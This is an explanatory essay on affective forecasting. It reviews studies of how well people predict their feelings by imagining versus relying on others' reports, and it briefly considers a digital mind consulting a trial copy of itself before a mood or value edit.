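# Other people's reports versus imagination in predicting feelings, and what this implies for a trial copy's report

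## What does it mean to predict a feeling from someone else's report?

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. Psychologists have studied it in earnest since about 1990, usually by asking people how an event will make them feel and then checking how they feel afterwards. Anyone who picks a holiday or a job makes such a forecast, and there are two different ways to make one.

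Suppose a woman is deciding whether to pay for a week on a tropical island. She can read the hotel's brochure, imagine herself on the beach and notice how pleasant it seems. Or she can find out how much one returning traveller enjoyed the week, and expect to enjoy it about as much. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2004) used this example in *Affective Forecasting...Or...The Big Wombassa* to argue that the traveller's rating is the better guide, even when the traveller is a random stranger and the rating contains nothing about the beach or the food. When Econlib (2004), an economics website, quoted the passage, one reader replied that he already checks with friends as well as guidebooks, and another that other people's tastes may differ from his own. Both have a point, because people outside a laboratory usually have both the brochure and a friend's opinion, and the opinion helps only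 to the extent that the two people react alike.

### The terms

Affect is how good or bad a person feels. It includes emotions, such as fright at a snarling dog, and moods, which last longer and need not be about anything. An affective forecast is a prediction of one's own future affect. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) divides such a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad (its valence), which emotions it will contain, how intense it will be, and how long it will last.

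People seldom get valence wrong, meaning whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) treats this part of the problem as solved and concentrates on intensity and duration. Wilson and Gilbert are a little more careful, since a rider who expects a thrill from a first roller coaster ride can find it dreadful. The woman with the brochure is probably right that the island will be pleasant, but she doesn't know how pleasant, or for how long. A traveller's single rating tells her something about the intensity of the feeling, but is nearly useless for predicting its duration unless she also learns when the traveller gave it.

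Psychologists call the brochure method simulation, which here means imagining an event to forecast how it will feel, not running a computer model. The brochure supplies event information, a description from which a person can imagine the event. The traveller is a surrogate, someone who has already had the experience that another person is trying to predict. The traveller's rating of how it felt is a surrogate report. Surrogation means forecasting one's feelings from such a report instead of from imagination.

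Surrogation in this strict sense is an odd thing to do, as an experiment in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* shows. Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked some respondents to imagine a doctor telling them that they had "a medical condition", without naming it. The respondents learned only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then had to predict their own happiness a year later. Because they had no disease to picture, they could base their prediction on little except that average.

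A person who simply adopts a surrogate report as her forecast can go wrong in two places. Let *r* be the report, *s* what the surrogate really felt, and *e* what the forecaster will end up feeling. Her error is then

*r* − *e* = (*r* − *s*) + (*s* − *e*).

The first bracket is the surrogate's error in reporting, and the second is the difference between the two people. If the traveller's week was worth 65 on a 0 to 100 scale but he rated it 70, she predicts 70 for her own. If hers turns out to be worth 60, she misses by 10 points, 5 from each bracket. The method is attractive because this error doesn't depend on her own imagination.

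*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) quotes a 2009 article in which Gilbert and three colleagues write that surrogation beats simulation when people differ little and imagination errs a lot, and loses when the reverse holds. This comparison assumes the surrogate's report is accurate, so the first bracket is zero. That simplification seems fair for a holiday rating, but it won't be fair everywhere.

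### How a forecasting study works

Researchers ask people to predict how they will feel at some point after an event, then ask them to rate how they feel when that time comes, and compare the two ratings. A single wrong prediction means little. Gilbert compares predictions to dart throws. Scattered throws show only that the player is no expert, but if every dart lands to the left of the bull's-eye, something is skewing the throws. The systematic error researchers most often find in these predictions is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

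The question that asks people to predict a feeling has to match the one that later asks them to report it, and in past studies the two haven't always matched. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) report a criticism by the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues of studies that asked people how happy they would feel about Barack Obama's election, then afterwards asked how they felt without mentioning the election. The change of question could explain part of the gap between the answers.

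Researchers also have to choose whom to compare. They can follow the same people over time. Loewenstein and Schkade (1997), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, illustrate this with expectant parents, who predict on a 0 to 100 scale how happy they will be on their child's first birthday and then, when the birthday comes, report how happy they are. This yields an error for each parent, and Loewenstein and Schkade think it is typically the best design. It has drawbacks all the same:

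- It works only for events that researchers can see coming, within a span that they can afford to wait.
- The parents may change what they mean by a number. After a year of extreme highs and lows, 100 may stand for something more extreme than it did before the birth. This is scale recalibration, and it can create a gap between forecast and rating, or hide one.
- Making the prediction can alter the feeling. A parent who predicted unbroken joy may be more disappointed by a mixed year for having said so. Another may not bother to look inward at all and just repeat the old number.

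The alternative is to compare forecasters with other people who had the experience. Wilson and Gilbert describe a simulated dating game in which students competed for a hypothetical date. The experimenters picked the winners and losers at random, and these students rated their mood. A separate group, the forecasters, estimated what their own mood would be after winning and after losing. Because the selection was random, the winners had no special disposition to be cheerful, so their ratings are a reasonable standard for the forecasts.

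Researchers cannot randomly assign people to have kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton compared healthy respondents' predictions with the ratings of people who already had it. They said one advantage of this design is that it avoids the problem of people reinterpreting the scale. That seems too strong. The healthy respondents' use of the scale doesn't change, but patients may use the numbers differently because they have lived with the illness, which would still distort the comparison between groups. Patients and students may also differ in age or temperament. Each person gives either a prediction or a rating, but not both, so the researchers cannot calculate anyone's individual error.

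Loewenstein and Schkade suggest a hybrid design in which only half the participants make a prediction, but everyone reports their feelings afterwards. If the two halves report different feelings, predicting probably had an effect. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) addressed the same problem differently, with two studies that compared different people and one that followed the same people, all on happiness after the start or end of a romance.

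The choice of design matters more than usual in studies of surrogation. Walsh and Ayton's respondents never contracted the disease, so the experimenters used the patients' average of 6.5 as the right answer. A respondent who copied the report would therefore have scored perfectly by construction. Such a study can show whether people use a report, but not whether the report was a good guide. Walsh and Ayton acknowledge that they assume it was, based on experiments in which the forecasters did go through the event, including one on speed dating.

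### Absolute and relative accuracy

A person who usually rates her happiness at 50 on a 0 to 100 scale might forecast that good news will raise it to 80, then rate it at 60 when the news comes. Absolute accuracy is how close the forecast level is to the experienced level, and her forecast is 20 points off. She predicted the direction correctly, but the error looks worse relative to her usual level, because she expected a rise of 30 and got a rise of 10.

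Relative accuracy is how well higher forecasts go with higher experienced levels, whatever the gap between them, so measuring it requires more than one forecast. Two more people in the example have the same usual level of 50. One forecasts 70 and experiences 55. The other forecasts 60 and experiences 50, so the news didn't change how he felt. All three forecasts were too high, by 15 points on average, but people who expected to feel better did feel better, and the correlation between forecast and experience is 1. Anyone who knew the pattern could correct the forecasts by halving each one and adding 20.

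A group's average forecast can also be right when every member's forecast is badly wrong. If one person overshoots by 20 points and another undershoots by 20, their average forecast equals their average experience. Many studies report only the gap between these averages, so they can miss such errors. In *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016) computed both the average gap and the correlation between individuals' forecasts and experiences. They could do so because the same 202 American adults had answered four surveys over ten years. A study in which some people forecast the feeling and others report it can give the average gap but not the correlation. That is one reason why the psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling, when they reanalyzed earlier data to measure relative accuracy, accepted only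 studies in which the same person made the forecast and later reported the feeling.

The right measure of accuracy depends on what the forecast is for. *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives Gosling's example of an HIV clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive result than they expected to be. The clinic has few counsellors and wants to know who will take the news hardest. Even if every client's forecast is too gloomy, they serve that purpose as long as the clients who predict the most distress are the ones who feel the most.

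Surrogation can reduce the average error of people's forecasts but make the forecasts worse for ranking people by how they will feel. Suppose the three people above had all adopted the same surrogate's report of 65 as their forecast. Their errors would be 5, 10 and 15 points, an average of 10, compared with 15 when they used imagination. But their forecasts would be identical and would no longer indicate who would feel best. A group can use one shared report to estimate roughly what level of feeling to expect, but ranking its members would require different reports for different people, or some knowledge of how each person differs from the surrogate.

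### From a maxim to a research programme

The advice to look at people who already have what one wants is old. A maxim in La Rochefoucauld's *Reflections; or Sentences and Moral Maxims* reads, "Before strongly desiring anything we should examine what happiness he has who possesses it." It appeared in an edition of the early 1690s, after the French duke's death in 1680, among some fifty new maxims that the editor attributed to him. The maxim asks for a bit more than surrogation does, since examining someone's happiness might mean watching him for a year, while a psychologist's surrogate report is typically one number.

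Experiments came three centuries later. Economists had long spoken of an outcome's utility, and Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, distinguished three meanings of the word: the weight an outcome has in a person's choices (decision utility), how it feels when it comes (experienced utility), and how the person believes it will feel (predicted utility). If that belief is wrong, a person can choose consistently and still end up with something she doesn't enjoy.

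Loewenstein and Schkade call the work of Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell the first to focus explicitly on predictions of feelings. In its best-known experiment, participants ate ice cream or plain yogurt on eight consecutive days while listening to music. At the start they predicted how their liking would change, and they rated the experience each day. The ice cream eaters correctly expected to enjoy it less over time. The yogurt eaters also expected to enjoy it less, but they came to like it more, or at least to dislike it less. Across individuals, predicted changes had almost no correlation with reported changes. In the terms above, the predictions had poor relative accuracy but not much overall bias.

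Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, built a long research programme on the subject. In 2003 they noted that most of the early work had recorded people's forecasts without measuring the feelings that followed, so it could not show whether anyone was right. Their own studies measured both. They first called the typical error a durability bias, then renamed it impact bias, because a single measurement after the event cannot show whether people overestimated how strong a feeling would be or how long it would last.

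Gilbert brought the programme to general readers in 2006 with *Stumbling on Happiness*, whose main practical suggestion was to ask someone who has already had the experience. According to the summary of a research grant to Wilson's university on the grants database Grantome, attempts to help people imagine better had mostly disappointed, and the investigators proposed to bypass imagination altogether. Their experiments on surrogation followed in 2009, and Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) reduced them to the advice to ask a total stranger.

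### A copy that goes first

A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs as software, might be able to ask a surrogate much closer to it than a stranger. Suppose it is considering a mood edit, a direct change to how it usually feels, or a value edit, a direct change to what it cares about or wants. The original, the mind that has to decide, makes a trial copy of itself, applies the edit only to that copy, lets it live with the result for a while and asks how it is. The trial copy seems close to an ideal surrogate. It shares the original's whole past up to the edit, and the original would become very much like it after the same edit, so the difference between surrogate and forecaster, *s* − *e*, should be small. The reporting error, *r* − *s*, is more worrying. A week on an island barely changes how a traveller rates holidays, but the edit acts on the mind that does the rating, and a value edit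 may change what that mind counts as doing well. No experiment has tested a trial copy. The forecasting studies used people as both participants and surrogates, so any conclusion about the copy is an inference from them. The original could instead imagine life after the edit, so the copy's report is useful only to the extent that it improves on imagination.

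## How well do people predict their own feelings by imagining?

Some of the best-known evidence for the impact bias comes from *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), which reported three field studies in Austin, Texas. In all three, participants rated how happy they were in general, from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

### Breakups, tenure and an election

A group of 194 students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their forecasts averaged 3.89. Students whose relationship had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, no lower than the current happiness of those who had never had a breakup (5.27). Forecasts of a happy event were almost exactly right. Single students predicted an average happiness of 5.79 six months into a new relationship, and students who had been in one for up to six months averaged 5.91.

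Some of the recently single students had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while the forecasters may have imagined being left. So Gilbert and colleagues studied an event that nobody chooses, being refused tenure (a permanent post) at an American university. They wrote to current assistant professors and to people who had been considered for tenure in the previous ten years. The 33 assistant professors who replied predicted that their happiness would average 3.42 over the five years after a refusal. People who had been refused tenure within the past five years reported an average of 4.71. The difference just reached statistical significance (p = .04), but this much-repeated finding rests on only seven people who had been refused. For years six to ten, the forecasts were about right for either outcome, because the assistant professors expected to have largely recovered by then.

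Both studies compared different people, and an assistant professor who dreads being refused tenure may work harder to avoid it, so those who were refused may have dreaded it less. The third study therefore questioned the same people before and after an event. In 1994 an experimenter stopped 57 voters as they left a campus polling station during the Texas governor's race and asked how happy they would be a month after their candidate won or lost. A month later she reached 25 of them by telephone. The supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George Bush, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but it was 5.33. One candidate's supporters numbered 10 and the other's 15, but the paper's text and table differ on which group was larger.

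| Event | Forecast happiness | Experienced happiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 | −1.53 |
| No tenure, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 | −1.29 |
| Election defeat, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 | −1.26 |
| New romance, six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 | −0.12 |
| Tenure, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | +0.66 |
| Election victory, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 | +0.50 |

The errors for the three bad events were similar in size even though the studies had different designs, which is more persuasive than any one of the samples. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies, the bias had an effect size, expressed as a correlation, of about .4 for bad events and between .02 and .12 for good events. They suspected that this difference arose because people fail to foresee how well they will rationalize a misfortune, but conceded that the bad events may just have been more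 extreme than the good ones.

### How will you feel, and about what?

When the experimenter telephoned the Texas voters, she asked how happy they were in general, not how happy they were about the election. They had made their forecasts with the result in mind, but a month later they could have been thinking about anything when they rated their happiness. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argued that this procedure inflates the bias. A woman who has just imagined her candidate losing, and then reads "In general, how happy will you feel?", may think the question is about the defeat. Her forecast may be right about that, but researchers count it as an error because they compare it with her later rating of her happiness in general.

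Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection in 1998. They replied that people who don't realize how seldom they will think about the event are making a genuine forecasting error, which psychologists call focalism, and that the questionnaire is not at fault. Levine and colleagues agreed that focalism exists, but it applies only when people understand the question and answer it wrongly, and they claimed that most people hadn't understood it.

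In a study of the 2008 American presidential election, 394 students who clearly preferred Barack Obama or John McCain forecast their feelings three weeks before the vote. Half forecast how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half forecast how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. On a 9-point scale, Obama's supporters forecast 7.43 for general happiness and 7.50 for happiness about his winning, and McCain's supporters forecast 3.01 and 3.06.

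After the election, the accuracy of people's forecasts depended heavily on whether the question was about their general happiness or their feelings about the result. McCain's supporters were happier in general than they had forecast, by 1.44 standard deviations, but they were about as unhappy about Obama's victory as they had forecast, with a gap of only 0.05. Obama's supporters overestimated their general happiness by 0.48 standard deviations and slightly underestimated how happy they would be about the result.

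Forecasts correlated .89 with feelings about the election result and .30 with feelings in general. The first figure is high partly because it pools Obama's and McCain's supporters, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's would be happier about his victory. When Levine and colleagues asked students to forecast their feelings about an exam grade, the equivalent correlation was only .31. They attributed the low figure to the broad category "lower than expected", which covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam.

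The exam study gives the best estimate of how much of the bias comes from people misreading the question. Some students answered the usual question about how happy they would be in general during the week after a disappointing grade. Others first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. They were then unlikely to read the general question as another question about the grade.

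Most of the students got a lower grade than they expected. Those who saw the usual wording had forecast a general happiness of 4.42 on a 9-point scale and later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who had answered the extra questions forecast 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. The extra questions thus reduced the error by about two thirds. The remaining third is harder to attribute to misreading, although some students probably still misread the question. In a follow-up, 32% to 39% of students thought it was about the grade even after the extra questions, compared with 57% to 63% under the usual wording.

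### The dispute over the effect sizes

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants. They measured each overestimate as Hedges's *g*, which is the gap between forecast and experience in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The overall average was 0.55, but it depended on how and when the researchers had asked about the feeling:

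- in general, after a delay: 0.80
- about the event, after a delay: 0.37
- in general, immediately after the event: 0.16
- about the event, immediately after it: −0.01

Only the first of these averages differed significantly from zero.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, rejected the analysis by Levine and colleagues. They objected that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, used a faulty classification, miscoded some of the studies they included, and pooled conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. For example, an experiment on how to cure the bias has a condition meant to reduce it, and including that condition lowers the average.

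Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in the same issue with *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, which reports how the corrections changed the numbers. Excluding the conditions meant to reduce the bias raised the 0.37 to 0.53, which is significantly above zero. Using Wilson and Gilbert's coding raised the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most contentious studies.

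Much of the second change came from two articles. One was about people who had bought something, and Wilson and Gilbert treated the price as bad news for every buyer, though some were pleased with it. The other was about a spring break vacation, which they counted as a good event for forecasts of pleasant feelings and a bad event for forecasts of unpleasant ones. Levine and colleagues objected that applying the same rule consistently would reverse the bias in several of Wilson and Gilbert's own landmark studies. Each disputed average used only about seven studies, so a few judgement calls could change it a lot.

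The exchange over these two averages doesn't address at least one oddity in the original coding. Levine and colleagues' table gives the 1998 romance study an effect of −0.10. That is the figure for the forecasts about new relationships, and the breakup forecasts, which were off by about a full standard deviation, seem to be missing. If so, the omission weakened their own case, because it lowered the average in the group where they expected the most bias.

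Wilson and Gilbert also thought it made no sense to call a question "delayed" when it came two minutes after the event, since people would obviously still be thinking about what had happened. This was an empirical matter, and Levine and colleagues ran an experiment on it, modelled on another study from the 1998 paper. A group of 94 forecasters read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. On a 9-point scale they predicted 4.92. Three other groups, of about 90 people each, read the story itself:

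- People who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33.
- People who first answered filler questions, such as how well written the story was, averaged 3.41.
- People who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

A two-minute video therefore increased the apparent error from 0.59 points to almost 2, adding more than the forecasters' own misjudgment did. This supports the decision to code brief delays as delays. It is weaker evidence that people can forecast an immediate reaction accurately, because those forecasts were still 0.29 standard deviations too high. That difference was not significant after a correction for comparing several groups (p = .16), but groups of 90 can easily miss a bias that small.

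Both sides accepted that people overestimate their feelings in general after a delay. Even with Wilson and Gilbert's coding, this bias remained larger than the bias in immediate feelings about the event (p = .03). Levine and colleagues never claimed that the bias doesn't exist, and they were right that Wilson and Gilbert had overstated their claim. It is still unsettled how well people predict the feelings they will have about an event while thinking about it. Depending on the coding, the average error is between zero and half a standard deviation.

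### Ranking feelings correctly

The dispute was mostly about absolute accuracy. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling examined relative accuracy, which is whether the people who forecast the strongest feelings later have the strongest feelings. According to Doré and colleagues, the average correlation between forecast and experience was .28 across 16 studies. Mathieu and Gosling concluded that forecasts are poor in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms.

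Calling these forecasts "accurate" is generous, because a correlation of .28 means that they account for about 8% of the variation in what people later felt. A clinic that asked clients to predict their feelings would be better than chance at identifying those who would take a positive HIV test hardest, but it would still miss many of them.

People can predict their feelings much better under some conditions. Doré and colleagues asked Americans about their sadness, fear, anger and other negative feelings over the September 11 attacks, within days and again in 2002, 2004 and 2011. In each of the first three surveys, people also predicted how they would feel around the time of the next one. The standardized relationship between predicted and later feelings was .57, twice the average in Mathieu and Gosling's studies.

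The average forecasts of sadness, fear and anger were also close to what people later felt. On a 5-point scale, the one-year forecasts were 0.13 points too low, the two-year forecasts were not reliably off in either direction, and the seven-year forecasts were 0.16 points too high. People also foresaw that anger would outlast fear. They felt the two about equally in September 2001, but correctly predicted that anger would be half a point higher than fear a year later.

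These forecasters had an advantage over the Texas students because the attacks had already happened. They didn't have to imagine the event and could start from their current feelings and adjust downwards, so in effect each had their own report to work from. Current and remembered feelings accounted for a little under half of the link between forecast and outcome. The surveys also asked about feelings towards the attacks specifically, and Levine and colleagues would expect people to answer that kind of question accurately. Only about a tenth of the 2,117 people who answered the first survey completed all four, although they did not differ from those who dropped out after the first in age, politics or the other background features compared.

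### Ordinary days

Most of these studies were about rare events, but *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts that people make all the time. Each evening for a week, 209 people in Australia predicted how they would feel the next day, rating four pleasant feelings, such as "relaxed", and four unpleasant ones, such as "anxious", from 0 to 100. Their phones then prompted them up to nine times a day to report how they felt at that moment.

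On average, people overestimated the next day's pleasant feeling by 3.3 points and its unpleasant feeling by 5.7 points. They could predict only roughly which days would be better than others. When someone forecast 10 points more pleasant feeling than was usual for her, her ratings the next day tended to be about 2.6 points above her usual level.

Forecasts for a whole week were worse. Before the study began, people predicted an average of 39.7 for unpleasant feeling over the coming week, but their momentary ratings averaged 23.7. They overestimated by about two thirds, although the study's main conclusion is that everyday errors are small. The gap was only half as large when people looked back over the week and gave it a single rating, so how inaccurate the forecasts were depends partly on which rating one trusts. Momentary ratings of pleasant feeling averaged only 3.3 points below the forecast.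 People overestimated both kinds of feeling even though nobody had asked them to imagine a particular event.

In their second study, Moeck and colleagues analysed two weeks of diaries from 69 Stanford students and alumni. Each morning the participants named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and forecast how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. They overestimated their unpleasant feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their pleasant ones by 0.15. Moeck and colleagues call these errors small, and they are small on a 5-point scale, but the events were mild. The average unpleasant rating was 1.71, only 0.71 points above the rating for no unpleasant feeling, and the overestimate was more than a fifth of that 0.71.

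All of these figures are group averages, which can hide individual errors. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020) asked 73 people in Germany to forecast how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks, and then to rate every meal and snack from 0 to 100. The average forecast was less than 1 point too low, but 30 people had forecast too much enjoyment and 43 too little. A person's forecast typically differed from their rating of a meal by 15.8 points. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because each person made a single forecast for dozens of different meals.

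People sometimes underestimate their feelings too. Moeck and colleagues cite earlier findings that people underestimate how pleasant it will be to talk to strangers and how much it will hurt when others exclude them. In *Divergent directions of bias*, Feng and Lu (2026) had 34 younger and 34 older Chinese adults read descriptions of scenes and predict how pleasant they would find them. A week later they looked at matching pictures. The younger group had overestimated their positive feelings, and the older group had underestimated theirs. The samples are small, but the result counts against advising everyone to expect less than they imagine.

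Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, consider it too simple to say that people generally mispredict how intense their feelings will be. They also note that recent studies of single emotions concentrate on excited or agitated states, such as excitement and anger, and rarely measure calm ones, such as contentment. This focus could make imagination look less accurate than it is, because Moeck and colleagues' participants overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would be the next day, but not how relaxed and peaceful.

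### What a report has to beat

For some purposes, imagination leaves little room for improvement. People correctly predict whether an event will feel good or bad, and they often predict fairly accurately how they will feel while they are thinking about it. Their predictions also partly indicate who will feel worst or which day will be better than usual, which a single surrogate report given to everyone cannot do.

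Reports have room to improve on imagination mainly in predicting general mood after a delay, where the average overestimate was 0.80 standard deviations. But people could also improve on imagination there by predicting no change, as two examples show. Richards's supporters rated their happiness at 5.00 before the election. Had they predicted 5.00 for a month after a defeat, they would have missed by 0.33 points instead of 1.26. Students who had never had a breakup rated theirs at 5.27. Had they predicted that figure for after a breakup, they would have missed the happiness of the recently single by 0.15 points, compared with 1.53 for their actual forecasts. A surrogate report that beats imagination in such a case may do so only because it shows people that mood changed little.

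A forecast of no change fails when an event does alter how people feel in general. Single students scored 5.17, well below the 5.91 of students in new relationships, and people predicted the difference almost perfectly by imagining it. So another person's report is most useful when an event changes people's mood and they imagine the wrong amount of change. The report also has to be about the feeling being predicted. A traveller who rates how he feels about his week on the island has answered Levine and colleagues' specific question. A listener who uses his rating to forecast her general mood next month will confuse feelings about an event with general mood, as the forecasters did.

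## Why does imagination go wrong, and which errors does a report avoid?

In 1998, Gilbert and colleagues listed six reasons imagination goes wrong, and more than one can affect the same forecast. The simplest is misconstrual, or picturing the wrong event. "Going blind" can mean losing one's sight slowly to an inherited disease or suddenly in a fire, and someone who imagines the slow loss may suffer the sudden one. A surrogate's report avoids this error only if the surrogate went through the same event the forecaster will face. The other five causes can mislead even a person who knows exactly what is coming.

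### Explaining bad events away

People are good at making the best of a bad outcome. A rejected job applicant decides that her interviewer was a fool, or that she never much wanted the job. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system, and the failure to foresee their effects immune neglect. The habits relieve bad feelings but don't add to good ones, so immune neglect can explain why people overestimate future misery but not why they overestimate future joy.

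The Texas voters in the 1998 paper showed signs of it. Before the election, Ann Richards's supporters rated George Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor, and they expected to think no better of him a month after the election if he won. A month after his win, they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

A laboratory experiment tested immune neglect more directly by varying how easily people could explain away a disappointment. Women at the University of Texas applied for a $25 job giving their opinions of products. Each read her answers to interview questions into a microphone, supposedly to business students in the next room. Some applicants believed that one student would decide alone, based on answers to questions with little bearing on the job. Others believed that three students would hear answers to relevant questions and would reject an applicant only if all three independently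 judged her unfit. About half of the women predicted their feelings. Every applicant then received a rejection letter and rated her happiness from 1 to 10, immediately and again ten minutes later.

| Change in happiness ten minutes after the rejection | Panel of three | One judge |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | −2.00 | −1.90 |
| Experienced by the same women | −1.26 | 0.00 |
| Experienced by women who made no forecast | −0.84 | −0.10 |

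The forecasters expected to feel about equally bad whether the single judge or the panel rejected them. Ten minutes after the rejection, the people turned down by the single judge were back to their starting mood, but those turned down by the panel were not. Presumably it is easier to dismiss the decision of one student who asked irrelevant questions than that of three who agree.

Immune neglect explains why the forecasters ignored the fairness of the decision, but it probably doesn't explain most of their overestimate. They expected their happiness to fall by 2.1 points immediately after the letter, but it fell by only 0.4 to 0.7, before they had much time to rationalize the decision. The evidence that fairness came to matter more over the ten minutes in feelings, but not in forecasts, is also weak, since the overall test was not significant (p = .18).

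The women who made no forecast can stand in for surrogates, although none of the forecasters saw their ratings. If the single judge's applicants had adopted the average rating of their counterparts, their average forecast would have been off by 0.10 points instead of 1.90. For the panel's applicants, the error would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. A surrogate's rating includes the effect of her rationalizing even if she doesn't know she did it. But her situation has to match the forecaster's. If the panel's applicants had used the average from the single judge's group, they would have been off by 1.16 points, more than when they imagined.

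### Thinking of the event alone

Focalism is the tendency to think about an event and forget what else will be going on. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) tested a simple way to counter it with 27 football fans at the University of Virginia. About two months before a game against North Carolina, the fans forecast how happy they would be in general after a win and after a loss. Some of them first filled in a "diary" for the Monday after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend in class, with friends, at meals and so on.

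Virginia won. On a 9-point scale, fans who hadn't filled in the diary had forecast that a win would leave them 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, but they were 0.14 points below it. The diary group had forecast a rise of only 0.08 points and were 0.54 below. The overestimate was therefore 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. With so few fans, the difference between those two errors was only marginally significant (p = .10). In an earlier study of 88 fans, the diary also made forecasts for the three days after the game less extreme, but it had no reliable effect on how fans expected to feel right after the game.

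The fans who skipped the diary also expected to think about the game more, and other students' reports suggest they were wrong. After several weekends in 1997, Wilson and colleagues asked fans on a Monday or Tuesday to list what had been on their minds. Of 283 answers, 3 mentioned the game. Another possible explanation for the diary's effect is that fans who had just planned an ordinary Monday were less likely to take the question as one about football. This would fit the objection that people misread questions about their general happiness.

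A surrogate avoids focalism if he rates his general mood on the Monday rather than his feelings about the result, because his mood already reflects the classes and meals that pushed the game out of his mind. Happier Lives Institute describes a similar case in a study by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. Californians and Midwesterners were about equally satisfied with their lives, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but people in both regions expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians were more satisfied with their weather. Someone thinking of moving to California would therefore learn more by asking a Californian about life as a whole than about the weather, which they already expect to be good.

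### Getting used to it

Wilson and Gilbert, in *Explaining Away*, define affective adaptation as the weakening of emotional responses after one or more exposures to an event. Rationalizing and distraction contribute to it but don't fully explain it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation for a health state classification system* describes how people adapt to an illness or impairment. They learn skills, such as walking with a stick, and they replace activities, as when a footballer with bad knees takes up a gentler sport. They may also expect less of themselves or change their minds about what matters. Healthy people who read a description of blindness tend to overlook this adaptation, because they picture going blind instead of having been blind for years.

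This neglect is only partial, since the assistant professors in the tenure study did foresee their recovery and were wrong only about its speed.

Focalism and neglect of adaptation both lead people to overestimate the misery of a disability, so Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, tried to correct each separately. Some exercises had people think about the rest of life, as the football diary did, and others had them think about adaptation. According to Walsh and Ayton, thinking about adaptation reduced the bias, and Ubel and colleagues concluded that neglect of adaptation explained the bias in health forecasts better than focalism did. Perhaps the diary worked for football because people soon stop thinking about a game, whereas a disability affects many of the other activities they might list.

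A forecaster who is reminded that people adapt knows which way to correct her forecast, but not how far. The right correction differs from one condition to another, and people can get the differences backwards. Happier Lives Institute cites a 2016 study whose respondents expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, when the reverse is true. Ratings from a depressed surrogate and a paraplegic one would already reflect how much each had adapted, so the forecaster wouldn't need to estimate it herself.

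This works only if the surrogate has had time to adapt. Suppose a man rates his mood at 20 out of 100 in the week he loses his sight and at 60 two years later. If a woman wants to know what years of blindness are like and hears only the first rating, she makes the same mistake as someone who imagines going blind, and she may trust the rating more because it came from a blind man. The second rating would be more useful to her, though it wouldn't prepare her for the first month. To predict how the feeling changes over time, she needs several ratings from one surrogate or ratings from several surrogates at different stages.

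### Projecting the present

People also use their present state as a guide to their future one. In 2003, the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues used the term projection bias for the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's current tastes. For example, a shopper who has just eaten a large lunch buys too little for the week because nothing looks appetizing. A related error, the empathy gap, is mispredicting how one will behave in a different state, as when calm people misjudge what they would do in a rage.

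Present mood can even alter what people remember having expected. In June 2008, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav had 52 students fill in a questionnaire while listening to either Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik* or a sombre movement by Mahler (*Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, 2010). The students then thought back to February and recalled how happy they had expected to be if Barack Obama became the Democratic nominee. The Mozart group remembered expecting 6.75 on a 9-point scale, and the Mahler group 5.54. The difference was only just significant (p = .05), and the evidence about forecasts is indirect because the music changed the memory of a forecast rather than a forecast itself.

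A surrogate's rating is the same whether the forecaster is hungry or full when she hears it, so it avoids the error of projecting her current state onto the future. The surrogate's own state can still affect the rating. If he rated a restaurant after fasting all day, his rating is a poor guide for someone who plans to go after a late lunch. If he rates the meal from memory a month later, his mood that day may influence the number.

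How far in the future an event is can also distort a forecast. According to Happier Lives Institute, people predict that winning a cash prize today would feel better than winning the same prize in the future. A surrogate's rating of his own win doesn't depend on when the forecaster will win.

### Why experience doesn't correct the errors

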